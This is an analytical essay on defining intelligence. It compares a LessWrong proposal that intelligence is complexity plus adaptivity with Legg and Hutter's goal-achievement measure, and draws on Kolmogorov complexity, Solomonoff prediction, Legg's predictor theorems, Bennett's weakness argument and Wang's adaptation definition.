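# Is intelligence complexity plus adaptivity? The proposal compared with Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

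## The proposal and the ideas needed to judge it

Few people who use the word "intelligence" can define it. Psychologists have been trying for more than a century, mostly with humans in mind. A definition that also covers machines is harder to write, because it cannot depend on brains, schooling or speech. The AI researcher Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), mentions a survey that found hundreds of definitions.

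Many definitions of intelligence differ only in emphasis, but there is a deeper disagreement about whether to judge a system by what it is like or by what it gets done. Some writers call a system intelligent when it is both complex and adaptive, where "adaptive" means roughly that experience improves its behaviour. Others consider only the system's results, however it achieves them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this second approach into a formula that gives any system a single score. The two approaches often lead to the same judgement, but they can lead to different ones about something as ordinary as a chess program that never learns.

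### Complexity with a target

*The harnessing of complexity*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum whose members write largely about reasoning and AI, states the complexity-and-adaptivity view plainly. The essay is mostly about how simple parts, interacting without a designer, can build up ordered and intricate things. Darwin and Wallace found the first such mechanism, natural selection. The essay adds Stuart Kauffman's work from the 1970s on the circuits that regulate genes, and then artificial neural networks. It argues that people are now learning to run such processes on purpose, and so to mass-produce "targeted complexity (or intelligence)" for tasks that nobody could solve before.

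The definition appears only in the comments. A reader asked the author to give up the word "complexity" and be more specific, and pointed to *Say Not "Complexity"*, a 2007 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had once asked a gifted young mathematician how an AI might work out the laws of a Rubik's Cube for itself. The mathematician began by saying that the AI would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another. Yudkowsky objects that the word feels like an explanation even though it doesn't describe how such a program would work.

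The LessWrong author kept the word "complexity" but defined it as the amount of information needed to describe a system. The author replied that complexity in this sense is necessary but not sufficient for intelligence, since a star might be complex but is not intelligent. The star lacks what the author calls "targeted complexity", the use of flexible or adaptive systems to create tools that can solve difficult tasks.

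This reply relies on more than complexity and adaptivity. The author excludes the star because complex systems can be ineffective at making decisions, which is a point about performance. The author also attributes adaptivity to the process that makes the tool, and requires only that the tool itself solve hard tasks. A chess network that learned by playing against itself would therefore still be a product of targeted complexity after its makers permanently stopped its training. To be testable on particular systems, the proposal needs to be stated more strictly than the author states it: a system is intelligent if and only if it is both complex and adaptive.

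The idea is also much older than the essay. Legg and Hutter reprint a 1952 definition by the psychologist J. Drever, which includes the capacity to meet novel situations "by new adaptive responses" and the ability to grasp relationships, where grasping more complex or abstract relationships shows more intelligence. Drever meant the complexity of the problem, though, rather than that of the creature solving it. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, required behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity".

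Djordjevic (2026) makes a related argument in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*. Crystals, hurricanes and flames all build or maintain order, but none is intelligent, and Djordjevic concludes that more complexity would not make them intelligent. In this view, they lack internal structure that is useful to the system itself, helping it predict what matters, act on the prediction and survive disturbance. A huge table of random entries has plenty of structure but is not intelligent, for the same reason. Hardly anyone disputes that complexity alone is not enough for intelligence, as the example of the star shows. The disagreement is over what to add to complexity, or whether complexity belongs in the definition at all.

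### Intelligence as ignorance

In the same exchange, the LessWrong author also claims that intelligence is a measure of how ignorant we are of the way a system reaches its decisions. This claim, which is easily confused with the first, is illustrated with four chess players.

One player is Sunfish, a hard-coded chess engine of 111 lines. The author says few people would call it intelligent, because anyone can follow its search procedure step by step, though this may take a long time. Another is AlphaZero, a large neural network that learned chess by playing against itself. Nobody can grasp how its many numerical weights work together, so some people would call it somewhat intelligent, even though a computer can still calculate every move it will make. We cannot calculate the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the human grandmaster, and most people call him intelligent without hesitation. The last player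 moves at random, and is either a pseudorandom number generator or a person choosing moves at random. The author asks whether either is intelligent and leaves the question open.

Complexity and adaptivity are properties of a system, whereas ignorance is a relation between the system and its observer. Suppose a club player loses to the chess engine Sunfish, thinks it clever, and then reads its code. The ignorance account implies that the engine has become less intelligent for that player, even though its code, its complexity and its inability to learn have not changed.

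The author's own limiting case, Laplace's demon, sharpens the conflict. The demon is an imaginary being with complete information about the world. No decision is mysterious to it, so by the ignorance account Carlsen has no intelligence at all for the demon. Yet Carlsen still takes a great deal of information to describe and still learns from lost games, so he is intelligent by the other claim. The two claims therefore can't both be definitions of intelligence. A person who moves at random is also a problem for the ignorance account, since onlookers can't predict the moves but still wouldn't call the play intelligent.

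As an observation about people, though, the ignorance claim has respected support. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, cites a 1948 report in which Alan Turing wrote that how intelligent we take an object to be depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the object's properties. One person may see intelligence in an object where another, who has worked out the rules of its behaviour, sees none. Turing also imagined a poor chess player facing an opponent hidden in another room, who is either another poor player or a "paper machine", a program that a person carries out by hand. The player might find it hard to tell which it was, and Turing reported having tried a version of this experiment.

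Proudfoot takes him to mean that our responses partly determine whether a thing *is* intelligent. A more modest reading is that they determine when we are inclined to call it intelligent. This reading fits the old line, quoted by Wang, that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet", meaning that once a program solves a problem, people stop thinking that the problem takes intelligence. People may well react this way, but it would be strange to define intelligence by that reaction, because engineers who came to understand their own machine completely would then have shown that it was not intelligent.

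### The rival in one sentence

Legg and Hutter went about it differently. They collected definitions from psychologists and looked for what these had in common. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, had written of "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". Others wrote of profiting from experience, solving new problems or achieving success in life. Nearly all of them describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Talk of success implies a goal, and the stress on learning implies surroundings that the individual does not fully know in advance. Out of this came a one-sentence definition, which says that intelligence measures how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

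This sentence omits the word "adapt", which is common in the definitions Legg and Hutter started from. They thought an agent that couldn't adapt would do badly across many different environments, so requiring a wide range of environments already covers adaptation. In their view, intelligence is the effect of capacities such as learning, planning and reasoning, and some other being might achieve the same effect through capacities that humans don't have. Their definition also leaves out the agent's complexity.

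MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, adopted the sentence for this reason. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) argues that we usually care how well an AI performs, for instance whether it could replace human workers, and much less whether it does so through consciousness, brute-force calculation or "complexity". MIRI adds that if two agents achieve equally much but one uses far fewer resources, that one seems more intelligent, so MIRI's working definition divides achievement by resources used.

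### What a working definition is for

No experiment could show either definition of intelligence to be false, so they have to be compared on other grounds. Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people already use a word, from a working definition, which proposes how to use it. In AI, a working definition also fixes what a research project is trying to build. Wang says a good one should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. He took these requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had faced a similar confusion over "probability" around 1950. Carnap held that such a proposal is never strictly right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory than its rivals.

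A definition that stays close to ordinary usage doesn't change the subject. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and simple but has nothing to do with intelligence. Some departure from usage is still acceptable. Carnap's example was "fish", which once included whales and seals, until zoologists found a narrower concept more useful. Wang wants a definition of intelligence to include ordinary humans, leave room for animals and machines, and exclude things that most people would not call intelligent, such as a program that sorts a list.

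A definition has a sharp boundary if it gives a condition for deciding whether something is intelligent or, if intelligence comes in degrees, a way to decide how intelligent it is. Defining intelligence through "mind" or "thinking" only moves the vagueness to those words, and Chen's short list of words to distrust includes "complex", "broad" and "deep". A definition is fruitful if the builder of an AI system can use it to decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore. It is simple, in Wang's sense, if it names a few essential features from which many others follow.

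These requirements conflict, and Wang admits that each researcher weights them differently, so applying them does not settle which definition is best. Complexity plus adaptivity is short, and it counts people as intelligent but not stars. However, nobody can apply it without knowing how much complexity is enough, how to measure it, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. By contrast, Wang, who himself defines intelligence as a kind of adaptation, admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition but sees problems with its closeness to usage and its fruitfulness. Chen judged six well-known definitions by the same four requirements and preferred a seventh, Chen's own, which combines the ability to predict with the ability to benefit from predictions.

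It may also be too early to worry about exactness. MIRI gives the example of self-driving cars, where engineers made progress even though nobody ever settled whether the term covered a car that follows a buried cable, or the Navlab car that crossed the United States in 1995 driving itself for 98.2% of the way. This is a fair defence of starting with a vague definition. It helps less once two vague definitions disagree about a particular system, because someone then has to say what the words mean.

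A definition of intelligence also differs from a test of it. The psychologist E. Boring treated the two as the same in 1923 when he wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter explain the problem with an analogy from mathematics. A random sequence has no regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a finite set of statistical tests. If passing those tests were the *definition* of randomness, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter prefer to define the ideal and then look for better tests of it. They accept that, as a result, no computer can calculate their own score exactly.

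Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, is the best-known test that people mistake for a definition. Turing conceded that a machine might think very differently from us and so do badly at the game. In a 1952 radio broadcast, which Proudfoot quotes, he said that he did not want to define thinking.

### Agents, rewards and programs

Legg and Hutter use a betting game to explain their terms, which are useful for both candidates. Before two tossed 50-cent coins settle, a player guesses whether they will show zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins, a wrong guess wins nothing, and the game repeats.

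The player is the **agent**, the term for any system that receives observations and chooses actions. Here the actions are the guesses, and the observations are the coins as they land. The **environment** is everything the agent interacts with, here the coins, the tossing, the paying out and the rule that decides the winnings. A game with the same coins that paid for wrong guesses would therefore be a different environment. The **reward** is a number the agent receives that indicates how well it is doing, in this case 1 or 0 dollars a round. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter chose to use reward because it can convey a goal without language, as when someone teaches a dog a trick by giving it treats.

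A **policy** is the rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions. "Always guess one" is the best policy when the coins are fair, earning 50 cents a round on average, while "always guess two" earns 25. A player who always guesses one is a **fixed system**, one that always responds to the same situation in the same way, whatever it has experienced. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, "always guess one" earns an average of only 18 cents a round, and "always guess two" earns 81. A player who keeps count and switches to two when heads keep coming will soon do much better than the player who always guesses one.

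The counting player keeps the same policy even as its guesses change, because a policy specifies what to do after every possible run of tosses, including the lopsided ones. Learning therefore happens within a policy and doesn't require switching to another. This matters for judging whether Legg and Hutter have left learning out.

**Kolmogorov complexity** gives "the amount of information needed to describe" something an exact meaning. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the thing. For a string of binary digits *x*,

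$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

where *p* is a program, *l(p)* its length and *U* the computer that runs it. Take a string of a trillion zeros. It is enormously long, but a program of one line can print it by looping a trillion times, so its complexity is tiny. A trillion digits from honest coin tosses have no such shortcut, and the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the string. Simple counting shows why. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, and each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits. This is some way from the everyday picture of a machine with many interlocking gears. As Yudkowsky points out in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity of all.

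*U* is the **reference machine**, the universal computer, or programming language, in which we count program lengths. The choice of machine affects those lengths. For example, a language could have a one-letter command that prints one particular random string of a million binary digits. The string would then have a very short program in that language, but would need about a million bits in an ordinary one. A program written for one machine can run on another if we put an interpreter in front of it, so switching machines adds at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. In the example, the interpreter has to contain the million digits, so it is itself about a million bits long. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be small for reasonable machines.

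Both candidates use complexity but apply it to different things. The LessWrong author requires an intelligent system to be complex. Legg and Hutter measure the complexity of environments, so that success in simple ones counts for more. They place no condition on what is inside the agent, so a very short program could in principle earn a high score.

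## What complexity means, and whether intelligence needs it

A system can be complex, and so can its environment, its behaviour and its goals. Any one of these can be complex while another is simple, so a definition that mentions complexity has to specify which one it refers to.

### Four things that can be complex

A program that repeats whatever someone types is one line long, but its behaviour is as complex as the text it receives. A neural network, by contrast, might have billions of weights and still give the same answer to every question.

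The complexity of an environment can also differ from that of the goal pursued in it. The AI researcher Goertzel (1993), in *Structure of Intelligence*, observed that machines could already play championship chess, but none could walk through the streets of New York, which rats do with little difficulty. The chess program has a demanding goal in a very orderly environment, with a few kinds of piece on a small board. The rat only has to get down the street, but its surroundings keep changing. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, the environment includes the rule that decides the rewards, so the complexity of a goal counts towards the complexity of the environment. But a complex environment isn't necessarily difficult, since the rewards may depend on only a small part of it.

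In *A Native Intelligence Metric for Artificial Systems* (2002), John Horst, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defined "native intelligence" as the "specified complexity" in a system's information content. Complexity is "specified" if it matches some independent pattern, which for a machine mostly means that it does something useful.

In *Exercising a Native Intelligence Metric on an Autonomous On-Road Driving System*, Horst later worked through the case of a self-driving car that comes up behind a slower object in its lane. The car can steer round the object on either side, straddle it, run over it, touch it, or slow down and follow. The evaluator first lists the right response to each situation, using driving rules that existed before the car did. The evaluator then finds the part of the car's design that produces those responses and estimates the probability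 *P* that some chance process would have produced it. One component of the score is −log₂ *P*, so a part with a one-in-a-million chance of arising by luck adds about 20 bits. The other component reflects how hard it was to produce the useful behaviour from what the designers already knew.

Horst counts only the useful part because improbable things happen all the time, and a long stretch of random code is as improbable as a good program of the same length. The evaluator therefore has to know that the design works before scoring it, so this measure of inner complexity depends on performance. A fixed system could score well without adapting, and Horst deliberately began with hard-coded, instinct-like behaviour. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) also list a separate notion of Horst's, "performance intelligence", defined as success at reaching goals in a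 complicated environment.

The same collection includes Goertzel's best-known phrase, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". The 1993 book reaches this idea from an older definition by Winkless and Browning, "the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions", and tries to make each part exact. An environment is unpredictable, roughly, if knowing a lot about its past reveals little about its future. Appropriateness is a number, *A*, that depends on the system's state and its situation. A system is more intelligent the better it keeps *A* high and the more unpredictable the environments in which it does so.

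This first version fails if *A* is the same whatever the system does, because every action is then perfectly appropriate and a stone does as well as a person. Goertzel therefore multiplied the system's success by the amount of computation needed to optimise *A*, and took the highest product over all choices of *A*. *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (Goertzel, 2002) restated the result more simply, saying that, other things being equal, a system is more intelligent if it can achieve more complex goals, or achieve them in more complex environments.

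"Complex" here means unpredictable when applied to environments and computationally demanding when applied to goals. Neither meaning is Kolmogorov complexity, and Goertzel does not require the system itself to be complex. Goertzel conceded in the 1993 book that there was no apparent way to estimate any given system's score, and in *The Subtle Structure of the Everyday Physical World* (2008) was still asking how to average over all possible goals and environments.

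### Complexity without ability

*The harnessing of complexity* uses "complexity" in roughly its technical sense, Kolmogorov complexity. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky shows how far this is from the everyday sense with an example in which the Earth is much more complex than the universe that contains it. If the laws of physics fit into about 500 bits, a program that simulates the entire universe needs only those 500 bits. A program that prints the Earth alone needs far more, because it also has to specify where in the universe the Earth is.

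Evolution gives similarly odd results. A computer program with no outside input could simulate a trillion years of competition between artificial organisms and then print the winner. The winner may look intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity can't exceed the length of the program, because the program is a description of it. A few million random changes to the winner's genes would probably kill it, but they would also raise its complexity enormously.

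Kolmogorov complexity is therefore a poor guide to ability. Suppose someone answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The answer sheet will almost certainly have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, roughly the maximum for a string of that length. It will also have about 500 correct answers, with less than one chance in a thousand of more than 550. If the questions are of the form "Is 7 × 9 odd?", a very short program can produce a perfect sheet. Adding complexity to a capable system doesn't help either. If a programmer attaches a million random binary digits to a chess engine that never reads them, the engine becomes about a million bits more complex and plays exactly as before. Yudkowsky compares this to swallowing a bucket of random bits.

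*A New Kind of Science*, by the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, gives a reason to doubt that the everyday sense of complexity, many parts interacting in intricate ways, would work better. Wolfram studied very simple programs such as cellular automata, in which each cell in a row changes colour by a fixed rule that depends only on the cell and its neighbours. Some of these rules generate extremely intricate patterns. His Principle of Computational Equivalence implies that a vast range of systems, including many with very simple rules, perform equally sophisticated computations. If intelligence is the ability to perform sophisticated computations, it should be widespread. Wolfram remarks that people who say the weather has a mind of its own are in effect attributing something like intelligence to a moving fluid.

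The principle is a sweeping hypothesis, but a much weaker claim is enough to challenge the proposal. Some extremely complex things, such as the weather, are not considered intelligent.

Adaptivity, the second half of the LessWrong proposal, is meant to deal with this, since storms and stars do not seem to adapt. Wolfram rejects that reply. A fluid that carves a lasting channel in a solid surface has a kind of memory, because the channel affects how the fluid flows later. A fluid flowing around a complicated object settles into a pattern that minimises the energy it loses, which can be thought of as adapting to the object. Wolfram finds that handling abstractions is just as common, and guesses that no general definition of intelligence exists. In his view, any workable definition will be tied to rather specific details of human intelligence, and attempts to define life have run into similar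 trouble.

That conclusion is too quick. If adaptation means a change in behaviour that is caused by experience and tends to make a system better at its goals, then water passing a rock does not adapt, because it would flow the same way the thousandth time as the first. A river that carves a channel is a harder case, because its past does change its behaviour. The only reason to exclude it is that it has no goal to get better at. The useful thing adaptation adds to complexity is therefore a standard by which a change counts as an improvement. Legg and Hutter start from such a standard and require nothing else.

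### A simple predictor that nobody can run

Complexity is not sufficient for intelligence, but it might still be necessary. One reason to doubt even this is a predictor that Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s. Its task is to guess the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far. It considers every program for the reference machine and discards those whose output conflicts with the digits already seen. Each remaining program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and the prediction is a weighted vote. If *x* is the sequence so far, the total weight of the programs that agree with it is

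$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-l(p)}$$

and the predictor gives a probability of *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*) that the next digit is 1, where *x*1 is the sequence *x* followed by a 1.

For example, a program that repeats "01" forever fits the digits 01010101, and so does one that prints those eight digits and then only 1s. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the weight of the first, so it hardly affects the prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the method as ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence updates the probabilities of competing hypotheses, applied to every hypothesis that a computer could calculate with. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI combines the same kind of prediction with a choice of actions.

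Solomonoff's predictor quickly learns to make the best possible predictions for any sequence that a computer can generate, even when chance plays a part. It takes only a few lines to define. Goertzel estimated that an AI based on the idea would need only a few hundred lines of code if memory and computing power were unlimited.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might print the next digit on the following step or never, and no general procedure can tell which. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains the standard reply, which is that some algorithms get closer to the right values with every step. But if uncomputable systems count, a system can be both extremely good at prediction and very simple to describe.

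### Why a general predictor has to be complex

The systems that engineers build are computable, and for these the answer is different. In 2006 Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a short program that really runs could be nearly as general as Solomonoff's method. In Legg's terms, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes and then gets every later digit right. It may use as much time, memory and data as it likes. Even so, Legg proved that if a computable predictor *p* can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to *n*, then

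$$K(p) > n - c$$

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n* or *p*. A predictor that can learn everything up to 10,000 bits must itself have a complexity of about 10,000 bits.

The proof constructs a sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor expects. Run *p* before any digits have appeared, and make the first digit the one it did not predict. Show *p* that digit, make the second digit the opposite of its next prediction, and continue forever. Against a predictor that always says 0, this produces 1111… Against one that starts with 0 and then expects the last digit to repeat, it produces 1010…

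The predictor *p* gets every digit of its contrary sequence wrong, so it never learns the sequence. A program can generate that sequence by running *p* and flipping each answer, which takes only a short instruction in addition to *p*. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than *p*. By assumption, *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, so this sequence must have a complexity above *n*, and the complexity of *p* can't be much below *n*. Random guessing doesn't avoid this limit, because the sequence can always take whichever digit the predictor gives a lower probability. Solomonoff's predictor is an exception only because no program can run it, and so no program can generate its contrary sequence.

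Legg also showed that predictors of nearly this minimum size exist. One of them has built into it a count, *h*, of the programs of up to *n* bits that print digits forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side, waits until *h* of them have printed enough digits, and predicts with one whose output matches the sequence so far. Once the sequence is long enough, only the *h* endless programs can print that many digits, so programs that stop printing are no longer a problem. Writing *h* down takes roughly *n* bits, and Legg's theorem implies that it can't be compressed by much. The same is true of the coin-toss answer sheet, which is useless, but *h* lets a predictor learn an enormous range of sequences.

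Legg extends the theorem to agents that act for rewards, since such agents have to predict which actions will bring rewards. A computable agent with sufficiently general ability must therefore be complex, so a definition that requires such ability does not need to require complexity separately.

A complex machine isn't necessarily a capable one. Yudkowsky discusses a similar result about the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will ever stop. A machine that solves it for all programs up to a certain size must itself have roughly that much complexity. Some people inferred that an AI could improve itself only by taking in complexity from outside. Yudkowsky replies in *Complexity and Intelligence* that the theorem limits what a machine of a given complexity can do, but doesn't guarantee that the machine will reach that limit. For example, Yudkowsky would "drop dead of shock"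 if a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, with 500 internal states solved the problem for all machines of up to 50 states.

Legg's theorem is also limited to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. A predictor that always predicts 0 is about as simple as a program can be, yet it learns any sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with only 0s.

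Another of Legg's results limits the theorem's practical reach much more. One short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, computes the *n*th digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, which is a very generous limit. After seeing *n* digits, this predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that fits to predict the next digit. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute therefore require a complex predictor. In a world without such sequences, a short program could in principle learn everything, although predicting the digit after the first hundred might take it more than 10⁶⁰ steps. Legg adds that the theorem still holds for measures of complexity that include computing time as well as program length. Even so, the theorem does not explain the size of a human brain or a language model, because neither can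 learn every sequence of a given complexity and both have limited time and data.

Legg's last theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about predictors, much as Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent and sufficiently rich system of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable. In each such system, once *n* passes some threshold, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*. If such a proof existed for some large *n*, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind, and print the predictor it was about. The program needs only the axioms and *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down, or ten bits if *n* is 1,000. The predictor would then have a description much shorter than *n* bits, which the first theorem rules out. Legg puts the threshold at only around 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, for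 reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine. He concludes that the search for very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### Bennett's case against simplicity

Solomonoff's method favours short explanations, on the assumption that they predict better. Michael Timothy Bennett disputes this in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024). He takes intelligence to be the ability to generalise from few examples, and argues that a rule's simplicity has no causal influence on how well it generalises, because simplicity is a matter of form (how the rule is written down) while generalisation depends on function (what the rule allows and forbids).

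Bennett proposes choosing the "weakest" rule that fits the examples, the one that rules out the least. He defines weakness using a vocabulary, a list of basic facts that might hold. A statement is a set of these facts that can all be true together, and its completions are all the statements that contain those facts and possibly others. The **weakness** of a statement is the number of its completions. A short statement is not always weak. Bennett's example is "all things are blue crabs", which conflicts with almost everything.

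The argument for weakness comes from Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*. Suppose that several rules fit all the examples seen so far, and that *u* further decisions might turn out to be correct in situations not yet seen. Any subset of these might be the correct ones, which gives 2ᵘ possible larger tasks. A rule that permits *a* of the *u* decisions can generalise to 2ᵃ of those tasks. If every task is equally likely, the probability that the rule generalises is

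$$\frac{2^{a}}{2^{u}}$$

With ten undecided cases, a rule that permits eight of them has a 1 in 4 chance of generalising, and one that permits six has a 1 in 16 chance. The weakest rule is the most likely to generalise, whatever its length. In a small artificial language, Bennett constructs two rules that solve the same known task. The first consists of a single fact and fits two of the language's six full descriptions, while the second consists of two facts and fits four. Someone choosing the shortest rule would therefore pick the first, and someone choosing the weakest would pick the second.

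Bennett then compared the two methods on binary arithmetic. Each task had 16 strings, each with four bits of input and four bits of output. A program saw some of the strings, formed a rule, and had to restore a missing bit in each of the 16. The table gives the share of trials in which the program restored every string correctly.

| Operation | Strings seen | Weakest rule | Shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
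| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. The 2024 paper mistakenly reports this as a "110 - 500% improvement", but succeeding 1.1 times as often is a 10% improvement. The smallest difference, for addition with six strings, is well within the margin of error. The advantage is clear with more examples, although these are toy problems in a single vocabulary.

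Bennett accepts that simpler rules tend to generalise better in practice. He explains this as confounding, in which a third factor produces a correlation between two others. For example, people picked up by an ambulance are more likely to die than other people, because serious injury leads to both ambulance trips and deaths. Bennett argues that weakness is the third factor behind both simplicity and generalisation. People design programming languages to be versatile, and natural selection favours versatile organisms, so the resulting vocabularies tend to have short expressions for weak rules. In a vocabulary that contained every possible fact, each rule would have a one-fact equivalent, so all rules would be equally simple. This is the sense in which Bennett calls complexity an illusion.

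That last step depends on how one measures length. Bennett counts the facts in a statement, so a one-fact rule is as short as a rule can be. But picking out that fact from an immense vocabulary takes many bits, so the information has moved from the rule into the choice of fact.

The proof that weakness is best also relies on a questionable assumption, that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends it by arguing that the environment doesn't favor any goal over another. Solomonoff's weights are based on the opposite assumption, that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones, and if the world is like that, the proof does not apply. Bennett acknowledges that other methods may do better on selected tasks.

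Other work gives firmer support to a different kind of simplicity. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the main mathematical theory of machine learning to justify regularisation, the practice of accepting a slightly worse fit to the data to get a simpler model. The classical proof applies to whole classes of models. Roughly, a class is simple if it doesn't contain a good fit for every possible dataset, so a good fit is unlikely to be luck. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that recent explanations of why neural networks generalise rely on the simplicity of individual models, and that no comparable proof supports those explanations. Bennett's doubts are reasonable on this narrower question about individual models.

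Legg's theorem still holds, because it applies to any computable predictor, however it chooses among hypotheses. For a program that always picked the weakest rule, there would be a sequence whose every digit it predicted wrongly.

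## What adaptation means, and whether intelligence needs it

Stars, storms and random strings can be complex without being intelligent, so the proposal that intelligence is complexity plus adaptivity relies mostly on adaptivity to pick out what is intelligent. But "adaptive" is as ambiguous as "complex". People apply it to thermostats, schoolchildren and bacteria, which change in quite different ways.

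### Four things people call adaptation

A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. This is **regulation**. The thermostat responds to its surroundings, but the rule it follows never changes, so it is a fixed system however well it keeps the room warm.

Suppose a more expensive thermostat records how long the house takes to warm up, then starts the boiler earlier on cold mornings. Its experience has changed what it does in the same situation, and the house is now more often warm by seven o'clock. This is **learning** within one lifetime, and it fits the definition of adaptation as a change in behaviour, caused by experience, that tends to make a system better at its goals.

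Whether a thermostat has goals at all is less clear. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised the problem in 2016. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on Sutton's essay *The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton adopted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. A thermostat clearly meets this standard, because anyone who knows the target temperature can predict what the device will do. A river that carves its own channel doesn't, because assuming that it wants something doesn't improve anyone's predictions.

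**Evolution** changes a population across generations. When an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in a patient, the few that happen to resist it multiply, and soon nearly all the bacteria are resistant, although no single bacterium has learned anything. **Transfer** means using what was learned on one task to do another, unfamiliar one. A program might improve at chess for years and still have to learn draughts from scratch, whereas a good human chess player would probably learn draughts faster than someone who had never played a board game.

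Writers on intelligence rarely say which of these they mean. Drever's "new adaptive responses" to novel situations come closest to transfer. Newell and Simon asked for behaviour adaptive to the demands of the environment, which a system with good enough rules could achieve by regulation alone. The LessWrong post attributes adaptivity to the process that builds a system, so evolution counts, as does training a network that never learns again. Chen lists environmental adaptation and learning efficiency as separate definitions of intelligence, which makes sense because a system can learn very slowly and still end up well adapted.

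Wang uses "adaptation" to mean learning within the lifetime of a single system. Xu (2024) uses it in broadly the same sense in *What is Meant by AGI?*, which defines general intelligence as adaptation to open environments with limited resources and calls adaptation, or learning, indispensable to intelligence.

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, admires Wang's definition but thinks the word "adaptation" is too loose. He points out in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020) that even sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket. He proposes that the adaptation must also be "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the agent or someone else can impose extra conditions on it at will. For example, a person asked to do the dishes without breaking any, or to do them before noon, will adjust. Nobody can give evolution such instructions,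 so the amendment excludes it. It also excludes the clever thermostat, unless its makers allow for new conditions, which is probably what most people would want.

### Wang's definition

Since 1995, Wang has defended a definition of intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge if it already knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the means to carry that procedure out. Wang is interested in systems that normally have neither sufficient knowledge nor sufficient resources.

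Such a system has to satisfy three conditions. It is finite, so its speed and memory are roughly constant and it has to manage them. It works in real time, which means that new tasks can arrive at any moment, not only when it is idle, and that a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. And it is open, with no restriction on what it may have to learn or do, even if the new information contradicts what it believes. A doctor alone on a night shift works under all three. There is only one of her, patients arrive unannounced, and some have symptoms that no textbook describes. (Legg and Hutter reject the part about resources, because they don't judge intelligence by what a system uses up.)

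Wang argues that a system can solve a problem and still meet his condition of insufficient knowledge and resources, because the shortage exists when the system starts on the task and the condition describes its situation as a whole. This is his reply to the possible objection that a system that solves a problem must have had enough of both. For example, a doctor may know exactly how to treat a sprained ankle, but that part of her job doesn't call for intelligence.

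Wang calls the opposite of intelligence "having a constant and invariant ability". In animals this is instinct, and in computers it is computation in the textbook sense, a repeatable procedure that turns each input into a predetermined output. *Intelligence defined*, a section of Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, says that an instinctive system always gives the same solution to the same problem, while an intelligent system's solution often changes over time because of its experience. A sorting program is instinctive by this standard, and so is a chess engine with fixed code, however strong.

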